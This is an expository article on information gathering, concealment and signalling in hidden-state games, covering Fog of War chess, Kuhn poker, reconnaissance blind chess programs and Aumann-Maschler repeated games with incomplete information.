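# Information gathering, signalling and the opponent's knowledge in games with hidden state

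## Hidden state, beliefs and mixed strategies

In many games, at least one player cannot see part of the position, which is called the hidden state. Poker players hide their cards. In Stratego, a board game between two armies, each side sees where the enemy pieces stand but not their ranks. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. In ordinary chess, a player can judge a move by the position it leads to. In a game with hidden state, a move also changes what each side knows, and both sides base their next moves on what they know.

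The first moves of a Fog of War game show this. Squares carry a letter for the file, a to h, and a number for the rank, counted from White's side. White advances a pawn to e4, Black answers with a pawn to d5, White's pawn captures it, and Black's queen takes that pawn from d8. The capture evens the material and lets Black see nine squares in White's half that were hidden before, six of them empty and three with white pawns on them. It also lets White infer where the queen is. White has no piece that could move to d5 and so does not see what made the capture, but Black has made only one other move, so only the queen could have reached that square.

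White can now attack the queen by moving a pawn to c4 or a knight to c3. Black would see the pawn, since the queen could take it, but not the knight, since no black piece can move to c3. Ten of White's 29 legal moves leave Black's view of the board unchanged, and of those only the knight move threatens the queen. If White instead plays a pawn to h4, another of the ten, Black sees the same board as after the knight move and may well use a turn to move the queen to safety when nothing is attacking it.

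All three effects that set these games apart appear here. Players choose moves to learn what the opponent hides (the queen's wider view), to conceal what they know or intend (the knight instead of the pawn), and to influence what the opponent believes (the harmless move that Black must treat as a possible attack).

### The rules of Fog of War chess

Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented the game in 1989 under the name Dark chess (Stannat, 2026). Its ancestor is Kriegspiel, a chess variant from 1899 in which neither player sees the other's pieces and an umpire announces captures, checks and attempted illegal moves.

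In Fog of War chess, the pieces move as in ordinary chess. After every move, each player sees all the squares their own pieces can legally move to and whatever stands on them. A player may not see the piece that threatens theirs. In an example from Chess.com's rules page, *What is Fog Of War chess?*, White sees a black knight because a white bishop could take it, but Black doesn't know the knight is in danger because no black piece is aimed at the bishop. According to the site's introduction, *Fog Of War Chess*, a player who loses a piece learns what captured it only if another of their pieces attacks that square. Hanibaaal explains to beginners in *Fog of War Chess* that a player can tell that something blocks a pawn but not what it is, and sees a pawn's diagonal squares only when there is an enemy piece to capture.

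A player wins by capturing the enemy king. Nobody announces check, so a king may move into an attacked square or castle through one, and the opponent may then take it. There is no stalemate either, so a player whose only moves leave the king open to capture must make one of them and loses. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), which introduced the Fog of War program Obscuro, points out that both players always know their own legal moves. They may not know that a draw is near, because threefold repetition ends the game automatically and can do so before either player is certain that the position has recurred.

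### Histories, information sets and strategies

The vocabulary for such games comes from game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded as a systematic subject with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In his Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*, Harsanyi names reflection on chess and poker as one of their sources. The economist Gul credits their book with defining two-person zero-sum games, proving that they have a solution, and defining games in extensive form, as trees of successive moves. Later work builds on the treatment of information in game trees in Harold Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953).

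A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum when a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. A *history* is the full sequence of moves and chance events that led to a position. The pawn moves, the queen's capture and White's knight move to c3 make up one history. Two histories can lead to the same position, and the difference between them may matter because the players may have seen different things along the way.

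An *information set* is the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen and done. After White's third move in the opening example, Black's information set contains ten histories. In four of them White has moved a pawn (to b4, c3, f4 or h4), in three a knight (to a3, c3 or e2), and in the other three the bishop, the queen or the king has gone to e2. Black has to choose one way of playing for all ten. Ten is very few for this game, in which Zhang and Sandholm report that an information set can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves.

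The definition relies on *perfect recall*, which means that no player forgets a past action or observation. Farina (2024) notes in *Foundations of extensive-form games* that solving a game can become intractable without this assumption.

A strategy assigns probabilities to the available moves at every information set where the player may have to act. A *pure* strategy always puts all the probability on one move. A *mixed strategy* chooses among moves at random with set probabilities, for instance playing the knight to c3 six times in ten. A player could also draw a complete pure strategy at random before the game and follow it throughout. Kuhn proved that the two kinds of randomizing are equivalent under perfect recall, so a player can randomize one move at a time.

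### Beliefs, and the strategy behind them

A *belief* is a player's set of probabilities over the histories in an information set. A small poker game, also by Kuhn, shows how a player forms one. Two players each receive one card from a deck of three (Jack, Queen, King) and put in an ante of $1. Player 1 may check or bet another dollar. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 either folds and loses the ante, or calls, in which case the player with the higher card wins $2 from the other.

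Suppose Player 2 holds the Queen, so Player 1 has the Jack or the King, each with probability 1/2. Player 1 bets. Player 2 thinks that Player 1 always bets with the King and bets with the Jack one time in five. Player 1 then holds the King and bets with probability 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and holds the Jack and bets with probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the King given the bet is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 5/6. A move that Player 1 makes more often with a strong hand than with a weak one shifts Player 2's belief towards the strong hand. A check would have been more informative, since on these assumptions Player 1 checks only with the Jack.

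The result depends on Player 1's betting habits as well as on the cards and the bet. Player 2 cannot see these habits and has to assume them. In the table, the Queen and the bet stay the same and only this assumption changes.

| Assumed chance that Player 1 bets with the Jack | Belief in the King after a bet | Average result of calling | Better reply (folding costs $1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 100% | −$2.00 | fold |
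| 1 in 5 | 83% | −$1.33 | fold |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | −$0.67 | call |
| always | 50% | $0.00 | call |

Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, state the general rule. With a factor added for chance, it gives the probability of a history h in an information set I as

P(h | I) = c(h) · y(h) / Σ c(h′) · y(h′),

where y(h) is the product of the probabilities that the opponent's strategy gives to the opponent's moves in h, c(h) is the same product for chance events such as the deal, and the sum runs over every history h′ in I. The player's own probabilities drop out. With perfect recall, all the histories in the set contain the same moves by that player, so those factors cancel.

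Both players in a poker game know how likely each deal is, which gives them a starting point for estimating each other's cards. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) extends this approach to situations without a deck. Its example is two competing firms that do not know each other's costs. Each firm has to guess the other's costs, then what the other guesses about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this regress with a lottery at the start of the game, which gives each player a private "type" consisting of everything that player alone knows. Both players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only part of the outcome. This turns a game of *incomplete* information, in which players are unsure of the rules or payoffs, into one of *imperfect* information, in which they know the rules but have not seen every move.

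Fog of War chess has no chance events, and all hidden information comes from the players' own moves. So c(h) is always 1, and a belief depends entirely on the strategy attributed to the opponent. Suppose again that Black's queen is on d5. If White picks legal moves at random, all ten histories are equally likely and the probability that the knight is on c3 is 10 percent. If White has worked out where the queen is, plays the knight to c3 60 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 28 moves, Black sees the same squares but the probability is about 82 percent.

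### Equilibrium and exploitability

If a player's beliefs depend on the opponent's strategy, and the opponent's beliefs depend on the player's strategy, the player needs a fixed point from which to reason. In zero-sum games this is usually an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. For example, one player hides a coin in the left or right hand and the other guesses which hand holds it. The guesser wins 1 from the hider if correct and loses 1 to the hider otherwise. In equilibrium both players choose each hand half the time, and the average result is 0.

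*Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy than against equilibrium play. A hider who chooses the left hand 70 percent of the time loses, on average, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round to a guesser who always says "left". The equilibrium result is 0, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.4. A hider who always uses the left hand has an exploitability of 1.

An equilibrium strategy keeps its guarantee against an opponent who knows its probabilities, but not against one who also knows how each random choice will turn out. Parker and colleagues call the assumption of such an opponent *paranoid*, and observe that in games without hidden state it is equivalent to ordinary minimax reasoning, in which each player prepares for the best reply. In games with hidden state the two assumptions differ, and the difference in the result a player can guarantee under each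 is what the player gains by being unpredictable.

### Why unpredictability matters

Zhang and Sandholm argue for mixed strategies in Fog of War chess. If one side plays a pure strategy that the opponent knows, the opponent can predict every move and is in effect playing ordinary chess against someone who still cannot see the whole board. Pure strategies are less of a handicap in poker because the deal already makes a player's actions hard to predict, and in small poker endgames deterministic strategies can come close to optimal.

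In their example, White opens by moving a pawn to c4 and Black replies by moving a pawn to d5. Black's move opens the diagonal from a4 to the black king, so White can threaten to capture the king by playing the queen to a4. White can also play a knight to c3, which adds to the pressure on the d5 pawn. No single reply by Black deals with both threats. White therefore plays the knight move most of the time and the queen move occasionally, and gains almost a full pawn on average. The occasional queen move makes the knight move strong, because Black cannot concentrate on defending the pawn while the king may be under attack.

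Hidden movement can also save a side that would be lost on an open board. In ordinary chess, a king and rook beat a lone king. Stannat proves that in Fog of War chess they cannot always force the win, even if White knows where the black king starts. With the white king on d5, the rook on h3 and the black king on d3, the black king has to leave the third rank and can go to d2 or e2. White does not know which, and a move that works against one square lets the king escape from the other. White can force a win with a second rook, or with a queen instead of the rook. A forced win has to work against every possible sequence of black moves, including one in which Black guesses right each time, so the proof does not show how often White would win against a king that has to guess.

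The ending with two bare kings can be analysed using probabilities. It is an immediate draw in ordinary chess, but in Fog of War chess play goes on because either king may blunder into the other. Zhang and Sandholm show that a king with two adjacent safe squares secures at least a draw. If the squares are d6 and e6, Black tosses a coin to choose one, moves the king there, and then shuttles between the two for the rest of the game.

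To win, White needs the black king to step next to the white king on Black's turn. White could try c5, which is next to d6 but not e6. If the black king is on e6 when White arrives, it moves to d6 and White captures it. If it is on d6, Black captures the white king first. White cannot check where the black king is before approaching, because a king reveals only the squares it could step to. The approach therefore wins at most half the time and loses the rest, so it averages 0 at best, no better than staying away. If Black always went to d6 first, White could count moves and arrive at the right moment. Black prevents this by choosing the first square with a secret coin toss, and one toss protects the king indefinitely.

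This protection fails at the edge of the board, where no randomized strategy gives Black an even game. Suppose the white king can stop the black king from leaving the eighth rank immediately. If Black's strategy ever involves stepping down to the seventh rank, White can wait on the sixth rank in front of the most likely exit. White then wins with the probability that Black chooses that exit, and otherwise retreats to a draw. If Black's strategy is to always stay on the eighth rank, the black king changes square colour with every move, so White always knows the colour of its square. Four squares on the rank have that colour, and at least one of them holds the black king with probability 1/4 or less. White steps directly in front of that square, loses if the king is there, and otherwise wins by chasing it along the edge. White's expected score is therefore at least 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

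## Choosing moves to gain information

The *value of information* is the rise in a player's expected payoff from making an observation before choosing. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The player may open one box and keep what is inside, or take a safe payment of 0.6. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, so a player who can't look first should take the payment. A player who pays a fee of 0.1 to look inside one box first will always find the prize, and gets 0.9 after the fee. The best the player could do without looking is 0.6, so the look is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 before the fee and 0.3 after it.

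A less reliable look is worth less. A look that identifies the right box 80% of the time raises the expected payoff to 0.8, so it is worth 0.2. One that is right 60% of the time also reduces the player's uncertainty, but it is worth nothing because following it gives an expected payoff of only 0.6, which the player could get without looking. Prior knowledge also lowers the value of looking. A player who already believes with probability 0.95 that the prize is in the left box can gain at most 0.05 from looking, and should not look if doing so reduces the payoff by 0.1.

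### When an opponent hides the prize

Little changes if an opponent, who loses whatever the player wins, chooses which of two equal boxes holds the prize. If the opponent used one box more than six times in ten, opening that box would be better for the player than taking the safe payment. The opponent therefore uses each box about half the time, and looking keeps its value.

The hider's choice matters more if the boxes differ. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, analyse a game equivalent to hiding a prize worth 1 in the first box or 2 in the second, with no safe payment. Without a look, the hider uses the first box two thirds of the time, and the player wins 2/3 on average whichever box they open. If the player gets a free look that always reveals the hider's choice, and the hider knows this, the hider uses the first box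 every time. The player then wins 1, so the look is worth 1/3. If the hider kept to the old odds, the player would win 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, and the look would be worth 2/3. The look shows the player nothing new once the prize is always in the first box, but the player still gains because the prospect of a look keeps the hider from using the second.

In the full model, the player pays for a chance of learning the hider's choice, and a higher payment buys a higher chance. The answer is always true, and the hider never finds out whether the player received one. As the price falls, the player buys a higher chance until it reaches one in two. Further price drops leave that chance unchanged but make the hider use the first box more often. With a third box worth 4, the player's chance rises in two stages as the price falls. It first rises to one in five and stays there while the hider stops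 using the most valuable box. It then rises to one in two and stays there while the hider uses the box worth 2 less often.

### Why an extra observation cannot hurt in a zero-sum game

The hider's reaction halved the value of the look but could not make it negative, because an extra observation never lowers a player's equilibrium value in a two-player zero-sum game. Let v be the player's equilibrium value without the observation. The player's equilibrium strategy secures at least v whatever the opponent does. A player who receives the observation can ignore it and follow the same strategy. The opponent has the same options as before, so the strategy still secures at least v, even if the opponent knows that the player has looked. The new equilibrium value is therefore at least v. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020)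 extends this result from finite games to a broad class of games with infinitely many possible actions and observations.

In other games, information can change how the opponent wants to act, which may change a player's equilibrium payoff. In an example from Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, a card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then Player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each receives $2, whether or not it is correct. If they name different colours, the one who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. The first and last rows of the table are Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's results, and the others follow from the same rules.

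| Who has seen the card | What Player 2 does | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | names the other colour | $3 | $3 |
| Player 2 only | names the true colour | $1 | $4 |
| Player 1 only, and Player 2 knows it | repeats Player 1's colour | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1 only, in secret | names the other colour | $6 | $0 |
| both | names the true colour | $2 | $2 |

In the third row, having the information costs Player 1 a dollar. Player 2 has reason to trust Player 1's announcement and repeats it, so the two share $4 instead of $6. Player 1 would like to promise to ignore the card and name a colour at random, but if Player 2 believed the promise and named the other colour, Player 1 would do better to break it and name the true colour for $6. Looking in secret doesn't cause this loss, so the loss comes from Player 2 knowing that Player 1 has looked.

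Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information can help both players, only the player who receives it, or only the other player, or it can hurt both. Jack Hirshleifer had described a related harm in 1971. People who would gladly insure one another can no longer do so once everyone knows who will suffer the loss. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study which outcomes a "maven", an outsider who knows something relevant to the game, can bring about by choosing what to tell the players.

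### Comparing one observation with another

David Blackwell studied when one observation is better than another for every possible decision, in a 1949 memorandum called *Comparison of reconnaissances* and in his best-known paper on the question, published in 1953. By his theorem, observation X is at least as valuable as observation Y in every decision problem exactly when Y is a *garbling* of X, meaning that someone who saw only the result of X could imitate Y by adding random noise. The look that is right eight times in ten is a garbling of the perfect look, since one can produce it by randomly switching the true answer two times in ten. Many pairs of observations cannot be ranked this way. If the prize is in one of three boxes, neither a look into the first nor a look into the third is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the odds and the payoffs. So no single measure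 of uncertainty can rank observations correctly for every decision.

Marcin Pęski extended the comparison to two-player zero-sum games in 2008. As Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel state his theorem, one arrangement of information is at least as good for a player as another in every such game exactly when adding some noise to the player's own observations in the first can give the same result as adding some noise to the opponent's observations in the second. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) draws the simpler consequence that a player does better when their own information improves or the opponent's gets worse.

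### What a probe costs

The argument that information cannot hurt assumes that the player gives up nothing to get it and reveals nothing new to the opponent. In board games, a player usually has to move a piece to learn something. The move uses a turn, may put the piece in danger, and may reveal information to the opponent.

Attacking an unknown piece in Stratego can have all three drawbacks. Both pieces reveal their ranks, and the weaker one leaves the board. A player who attacks with a weak piece will probably lose it. A strong piece is more likely to survive, but the opponent then knows its rank and can avoid it or send something stronger after it. If the defending piece survives, the opponent also knows that its rank is no longer secret. Ignoring the result would not undo any of this, so the earlier guarantee does not apply. In the Fog of War opening described above, Black's queen likewise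 gained a wider view but revealed its position.

These effects are hard to separate in actual play. Murphy (2026) observes in *InfoChess* that some moves by DeepMind's Stratego program look like bluffs, while others seem to combine material gain with learning or concealment in proportions that are hard to measure. A program that searches as if both players could see the whole board gives no value to probing for information.

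### Sensing in reconnaissance blind chess

Reconnaissance blind chess is a chess variant that separates looking from moving. A player cannot see the opponent's pieces but inspects a 3 × 3 area of the board before each move. A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that included Guseman, Schreurs and Dunne (2016) introduced the original version as a test bed for managing military sensors. Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues (2023), in *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022*, explain that the opponent never learns which area the player inspected. Both players learn where captures take place, but not which pieces were involved.

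Sensing in this game doesn't use up a turn, expose a piece or reveal anything to the opponent. The player gives up only the chance to inspect a different area. Programs that play the game choose among the 36 areas in different ways.

The program Oracle first looks for possible checks and otherwise inspects the area that should leave the fewest boards still possible. StrangeFish, the winner of the 2019 competition, also considers how the result would affect its evaluation of the position. *Fianchetto*, by Taufeeque, Tongia and Kalyanakrishnan, describes its method. For each area, StrangeFish samples the boards that are still possible and groups them by what the area would show. It then computes α, the difference between its current score for the position and its expected score after sensing, and β, the expected reduction in the number of possible boards. It inspects the area with the highest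 α + C·β, where C is a constant. StrangeFish beat Oracle 39–21 in a 60-game match. The two programs are otherwise similar, except that Oracle chooses its moves by a simpler vote among the possible boards, so sensing may not explain the whole margin.

In the 2022 tournament, 18 programs played 9,180 games. The table gives the sensing rules of five of these programs and the median number of boards still possible after they sensed.

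| Program | How it chooses where to look | Median boards left | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrangeFish2 | best expected outcome for the current turn | 32 | 1 |
| ROOKie | most agreement among the possible boards on the next move | 29 | 5 |
| Oracle | possible checks, otherwise fewest boards | 16 | 6 |
| JKU-CODA | fewer boards and a surer evaluation of its favoured move | 29 | 8 |
| trout | squares with a recent or expected capture, otherwise at random | 214 | 11 |

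StrangeFish2 won with a median number of possible boards twice that of Oracle, while SomeRegret had the lowest median, 13, and finished tenth. The ten strongest programs all kept the median below 35, so a program does need to control its uncertainty, but below that level Gardner and colleagues found no strong link between fewer boards and a better rank. Gardner, Lowman and colleagues (2020) report the same pattern for the 2019 tournament in *The First International Competition in Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess*: the two best programs reduced the number of boards less than some of their rivals did.

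The number of possible boards is a poor measure of what a player needs to know. Counting treats every board as equally likely, but ten boards leave less doubt than two equally likely ones if one of the ten has a probability of 99 percent. It also counts boards separately when they call for the same move, even though the player doesn't need to tell them apart. The tournament is only indirect evidence about sensing, because the programs also differed in how they evaluated positions and chose moves.

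Even good sensing leaves most of the history hidden. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2018) found that the average information set in this game is far larger than in two-player limit hold'em poker, including for programs that sense effectively. A player who has narrowed the board down to one position still does not know where the opponent has looked. The opponent has 36 choices of where to look each turn, which allows more than 10¹⁵ possible sequences over ten turns.

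### Learning from an empty view

A player who looks into one of the two boxes and finds it empty knows that the prize is in the other. Seeing nothing is also informative in larger games, though usually less so. Murphy studies this in InfoChess, a game without captures in which players score by assigning probabilities to the squares where the enemy king might be. The expected information gain of a move is

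H(before) − q · H(after, if the king is still hidden),

where H is the entropy of the player's belief, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and q is the probability that the move does not reveal the king.

Suppose the king is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and a move reveals four of them. There is a one in four chance that the player sees the king, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise, the king is on one of the other 12 squares, which leaves about 3.585 bits. The expected gain is 4 − 0.75 × 3.585, or about 1.3 bits. Nearly a quarter of that gain comes from the cases in which the player doesn't see the king.

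Murphy compared programs that moved to see as many new squares as possible with programs that used this formula and a learned belief about the king's position. The programs that used the formula scored higher. Those that also moved their own king out of view lowered the opponent's score. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, beat them all. Late in the game, it appeared to move in ways that the learned belief did not predict. An opponent who moves unpredictably can therefore make both a player's belief and the estimate of what a look will gain less accurate.

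Counting visible squares can be useful. Zhang and Sandholm tested a version of Obscuro that judged Fog of War positions only by material and the number of squares each side could see. This version scored 55 percent against the best earlier program. The full version, which uses an evaluation from ordinary chess, scored 82 percent against the same program.

### Sweeping the board with a queen

Seeing no enemy piece also rules out squares, and this information can be enough to force a win. In Stannat's proof that a king and queen always beat a lone king in Fog of War chess, White keeps reducing the set of squares where the black king might be. White first brings the king to a corner, say a1, and the queen next to it, on a2. If the black king takes the queen, the white king captures it and wins. The queen then moves to b2 and the king to b1, and they continue along the edge in this way until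 the queen reaches h2.

If the black king is on the second rank during this sweep, the queen captures it. If it is on the first rank, the queen drives it along the edge until it runs out of squares. If neither happens, the black king must be on one of the other six ranks, and White has excluded 16 squares without needing to see it. Further sweeps confine it to three lines of eight squares, then two, then one, where White can force the capture. During these later sweeps, the queen may see the black king when it is Black's turn. The king can then move out of view, but only to a few squares, and White advances to cut off some of them.

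A single rook cannot sweep in this way. It covers at most five squares of the three-by-three block centred on the black king, and the white king cannot safely cover the rest. What White learns also goes out of date too quickly. Suppose White moves the rook to the d-file and sees the black king on d2. The king may then be able to step to c1, c2, e1 or e2, so White again has four squares to consider. Looking along another file may reveal the king or rule out some squares, but Black's next move restores the uncertainty. The proof that White cannot guarantee a win shows that, whatever White does, Black can return to such a cluster of squares, capture a piece or escape towards the centre.

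Two rooks succeed because they can protect each other and close off the board one line at a time. The proofs for the queen and the two rooks assume that White knows where the black king starts, and they do not account for the draw rules. Stannat suspects that the queen's method takes more than 50 moves, in which case the game could end in an automatic draw before checkmate. The method with two rooks should be fast enough.

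### Deciding where to send scouts

A sweep can eventually cover the whole board, but a player with limited resources has to choose what to leave unwatched. *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as continuous, whereas in many earlier models a player can only look or not look. In its example, a defender guards a tower that an attacker can approach from three directions. The attacker prefers one direction, but the defender considers all three equally likely.

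The defender first divides its scouts among three directions, in shares r₁, r₂ and r₃ that add up to 1. If the attacker prefers direction i, the scouts report it with probability rᵢ and otherwise report nothing. The attacker knows these shares and what the scouts reported. Both sides then divide their forces among the three directions in a zero-sum game. Each unit of the attacker's forces counts as three in the preferred direction and as two in the others.

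The defender's expected loss is almost the same however they divide the scouts, because the gains in some cases nearly cancel the losses in others. The small differences favour sending all the scouts in one direction. This may be because the defender then learns more when the scouts report nothing. The chance of a warning is (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3, which is 1/3 for any division. If the defender divides the scouts evenly and hears nothing, all three directions remain equally likely. If all the scouts watch the first direction and report nothing, the attacker must prefer one of the other two, and the defender can split the forces between them.

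After a warning, both sides commit all their forces to the attacker's preferred direction. The attacker knows that the defender has been warned but still does best there, because the extra strength outweighs the loss of surprise. Palafox and colleagues then make one direction more dangerous by raising the attacker's multiplier there from 3 to 5. A defender who hears nothing then sometimes commits forces to that direction even when the scouts have made an attack there unlikely. These results come from computed examples with particular strengths, so the near-indifference between scouting plans may not hold in other games. The attacker's preference is also fixed in advance, so this attacker cannot change it to make the scouting less useful, whereas the hider in the two-box game could respond to the threat of a look by choosing a different box.

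## Concealing what one knows

A player must act on knowledge of the opponent's hidden state to benefit from it, but the opponent can often infer from the action what the player knows. A Stratego player who has found the opponent's strongest piece can keep valuable pieces away from it. If those pieces all turn aside at the same point, the opponent may realise that the strongest piece's rank is no longer secret. In *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe this dilemma as a trade-off between short-term gain and the long-term advantage of being better informed.

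Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out the theory of this trade-off during the Cold War. In 1964 Mathematica, a consulting firm founded by Morgenstern and Kuhn, began advising the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the Geneva talks with the Soviet Union. Aumann recalls in Hart (2006), *An interview with Robert Aumann*, that he and Maschler saw the talks as a repeated game in which neither side knew the other's arsenal. An American proposal could change what the Soviet side believed about American weapons, and so what it did in later rounds. In the gradual disarmament problem that Aumann and his colleagues studied, neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to itself. He sums up the main insight as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

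The group reported its results to the agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports circulated mainly as bootlegged copies until MIT Press published them in 1995 as the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Sorin recalls in a review of the book that specialists knew the reports by code numbers such as ACDA ST/80.

### Three games with one informed player

In the basic model, chance picks one of several states, for instance A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Both players know p, but only the informed player learns the state, which then stays fixed. The players play many rounds. In each round, the informed player chooses a row of a payoff table while the opponent chooses a column, and then both see both choices. The state determines which table applies and so how much the opponent pays. The opponent does not see the payoffs during play, since they could reveal the state.

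Both players care about their average payoff over a long run. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) report in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that Aumann and Maschler chose this average because it suits games that will end at a time the players do not know, or that are too long for them to plan around the end.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as the book, works through three standard examples. In each, the two states are equally likely. These are the informed player's payoffs in the matching game:

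| Row | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The informed player could choose Top in state A and Bottom in state B. In the first round the opponent cannot tell which column is safe, so this earns 1/2 on average. But the choice of row reveals the state, so from the second round on the opponent plays Right in state A and Left in state B. The informed player then earns nothing more, and the long-run average is 0.

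The informed player does better by tossing a coin between Top and Bottom in every round. This is *non-revealing play*, which does not depend on what the player privately knows, so the opponent learns nothing from it. If the opponent plays Left, the informed player wins 1 when the state is A and the coin picks Top, which has probability 1/4. If the opponent plays Right, the win requires state B and Bottom, which also has probability 1/4. The average payoff is 1/4 in every round, and no strategy does better in the long run. A player who did not know the state could do just as well, so knowing it has no long-run value here.

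If the signs are reversed, so that the informed player loses 1 wherever the table shows a 1, the player should use the knowledge fully. Choosing Bottom in state A and Top in state B avoids every loss, even after the opponent works out the state. This strategy earns 0, whereas the coin toss would lose 1/4 per round.

In the last example, neither silence nor full disclosure is best:

| Row | A, Left | A, Middle | A, Right | B, Left | B, Middle | B, Right |
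|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows the state plays Middle in A and Left in B, so the payoff is 0. An opponent who has learned nothing plays Right. Top and Bottom then each yield 2 or −2 with equal probability, so the average payoff is again 0.

The informed player can earn 1 by running a lottery before the first round. In state A it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state B it does the reverse. The player then uses the chosen row in every round. An opponent who sees Top assigns state A a probability of (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4. The expected cost of each column is now:

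- Left: 3/4 × 4 = 3
- Middle: 1/4 × 4 = 1
- Right: 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1

The opponent loses at least 1 per round, because State A has become likely enough that playing Right leads to a loss, but not certain enough that playing Middle avoids one. The same calculation, with the states exchanged, applies after Bottom. The informed player has to choose the less expected row one time in four because the row would otherwise reveal the state, much as a poker player has to bluff occasionally.

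### The long-run value

Let u(p) be the value of a single round when the probability of state A is p and the informed player ignores their knowledge of the state. Both players then face the average of the two payoff tables, weighted by p and 1 − p. In the matching game, the average payoff is p for Top against Left, 1 − p for Bottom against Right, and 0 for the other combinations. The informed player does best by choosing Top with probability 1 − p, which gives an average payoff of p(1 − p) against either column, so u(p) = p(1 − p).

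Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. A string stretched tight over the top of the graph of u would trace cav u, running straight across any dips and lying on the graph elsewhere.

| Game | u(p) | Silence at p = 1/2 | Full disclosure | Long-run value at p = 1/2 |
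|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching game | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| signs reversed | −p(1 − p) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| three columns | smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p and \|4p − 2\| | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the three-column game, the graph of u has peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and dips to 0 between them. The lottery moves the opponent's belief from the bottom of the dip to one of the peaks.

### Splitting the opponent's belief

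The proof that the informed player can get cav u(p) starts from a limit on what any signal can do. Suppose the player sends signal s with overall probability λₛ, and the opponent's belief in state A then becomes pₛ. Bayes' rule requires these beliefs to average back to the prior:

Σ λₛ pₛ = p.

Signalling that sometimes makes the opponent more confident of state A must therefore sometimes make the opponent less confident of it. Aumann and Maschler's *splitting lemma* shows that, conversely, the informed player can produce any set of beliefs that averages to p. To produce belief pₛ with probability λₛ, the player sends signal s with probability λₛpₛ/p in state A and λₛ(1 − pₛ)/(1 − p) in state B. For equally likely beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4, this gives the probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 used in the lottery.

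After the signal, the player ignores any information the opponent still lacks and earns u(pₛ) per round. The average payoff over all signals is Σ λₛ u(pₛ). With two signals, this is the height at p of a straight line between two points on the graph of u, and the best choice of points gives cav u(p). The player can send the signal through the first few moves, and any payoff lost in those moves does not affect the long-run average.

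The informed player cannot do better because using the knowledge also reveals it. A player uses the knowledge only by choosing rows with different probabilities in different states. Renault shows that the expected shift in the opponent's belief in each round equals the average amount by which these probabilities vary with the state. This assumes that the opponent knows the informed player's strategy.

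The opponent's belief cannot keep shifting by large amounts, since it stays between 0 and 1 and has no predictable drift. Its expected squared changes add up to at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts. Eventually the belief hardly moves, which means the informed player is hardly using their knowledge, and the opponent can hold the payoff close to u at the current belief. The average of u over the beliefs that may result is at most cav u(p).

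The same argument limits the gain in a game of T rounds. If M is the largest payoff in absolute value and there are two states, the average payoff exceeds cav u(p) by at most

2M √(p(1 − p)) / √T.

In the matching game at p = 1/2, this bound is 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds, knowing the state can therefore raise the average payoff above 1/4 by at most 0.01.

In practice the opponent does not know the informed player's strategy, so they cannot be sure how to update their belief about the state. Aumann and Maschler avoided this problem by using a theorem that Blackwell published in 1956. The opponent keeps two running averages, one of what the informed player would have earned if the state were A and one for state B, and chooses columns to keep both low. In the matching game the target for each is 1/4. If the informed player chooses Top too often, the average for state A rises, and the opponent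 responds with Right, against which Top earns nothing in either state. The method does not require a belief about the state, so a misleading signal cannot make it fail.

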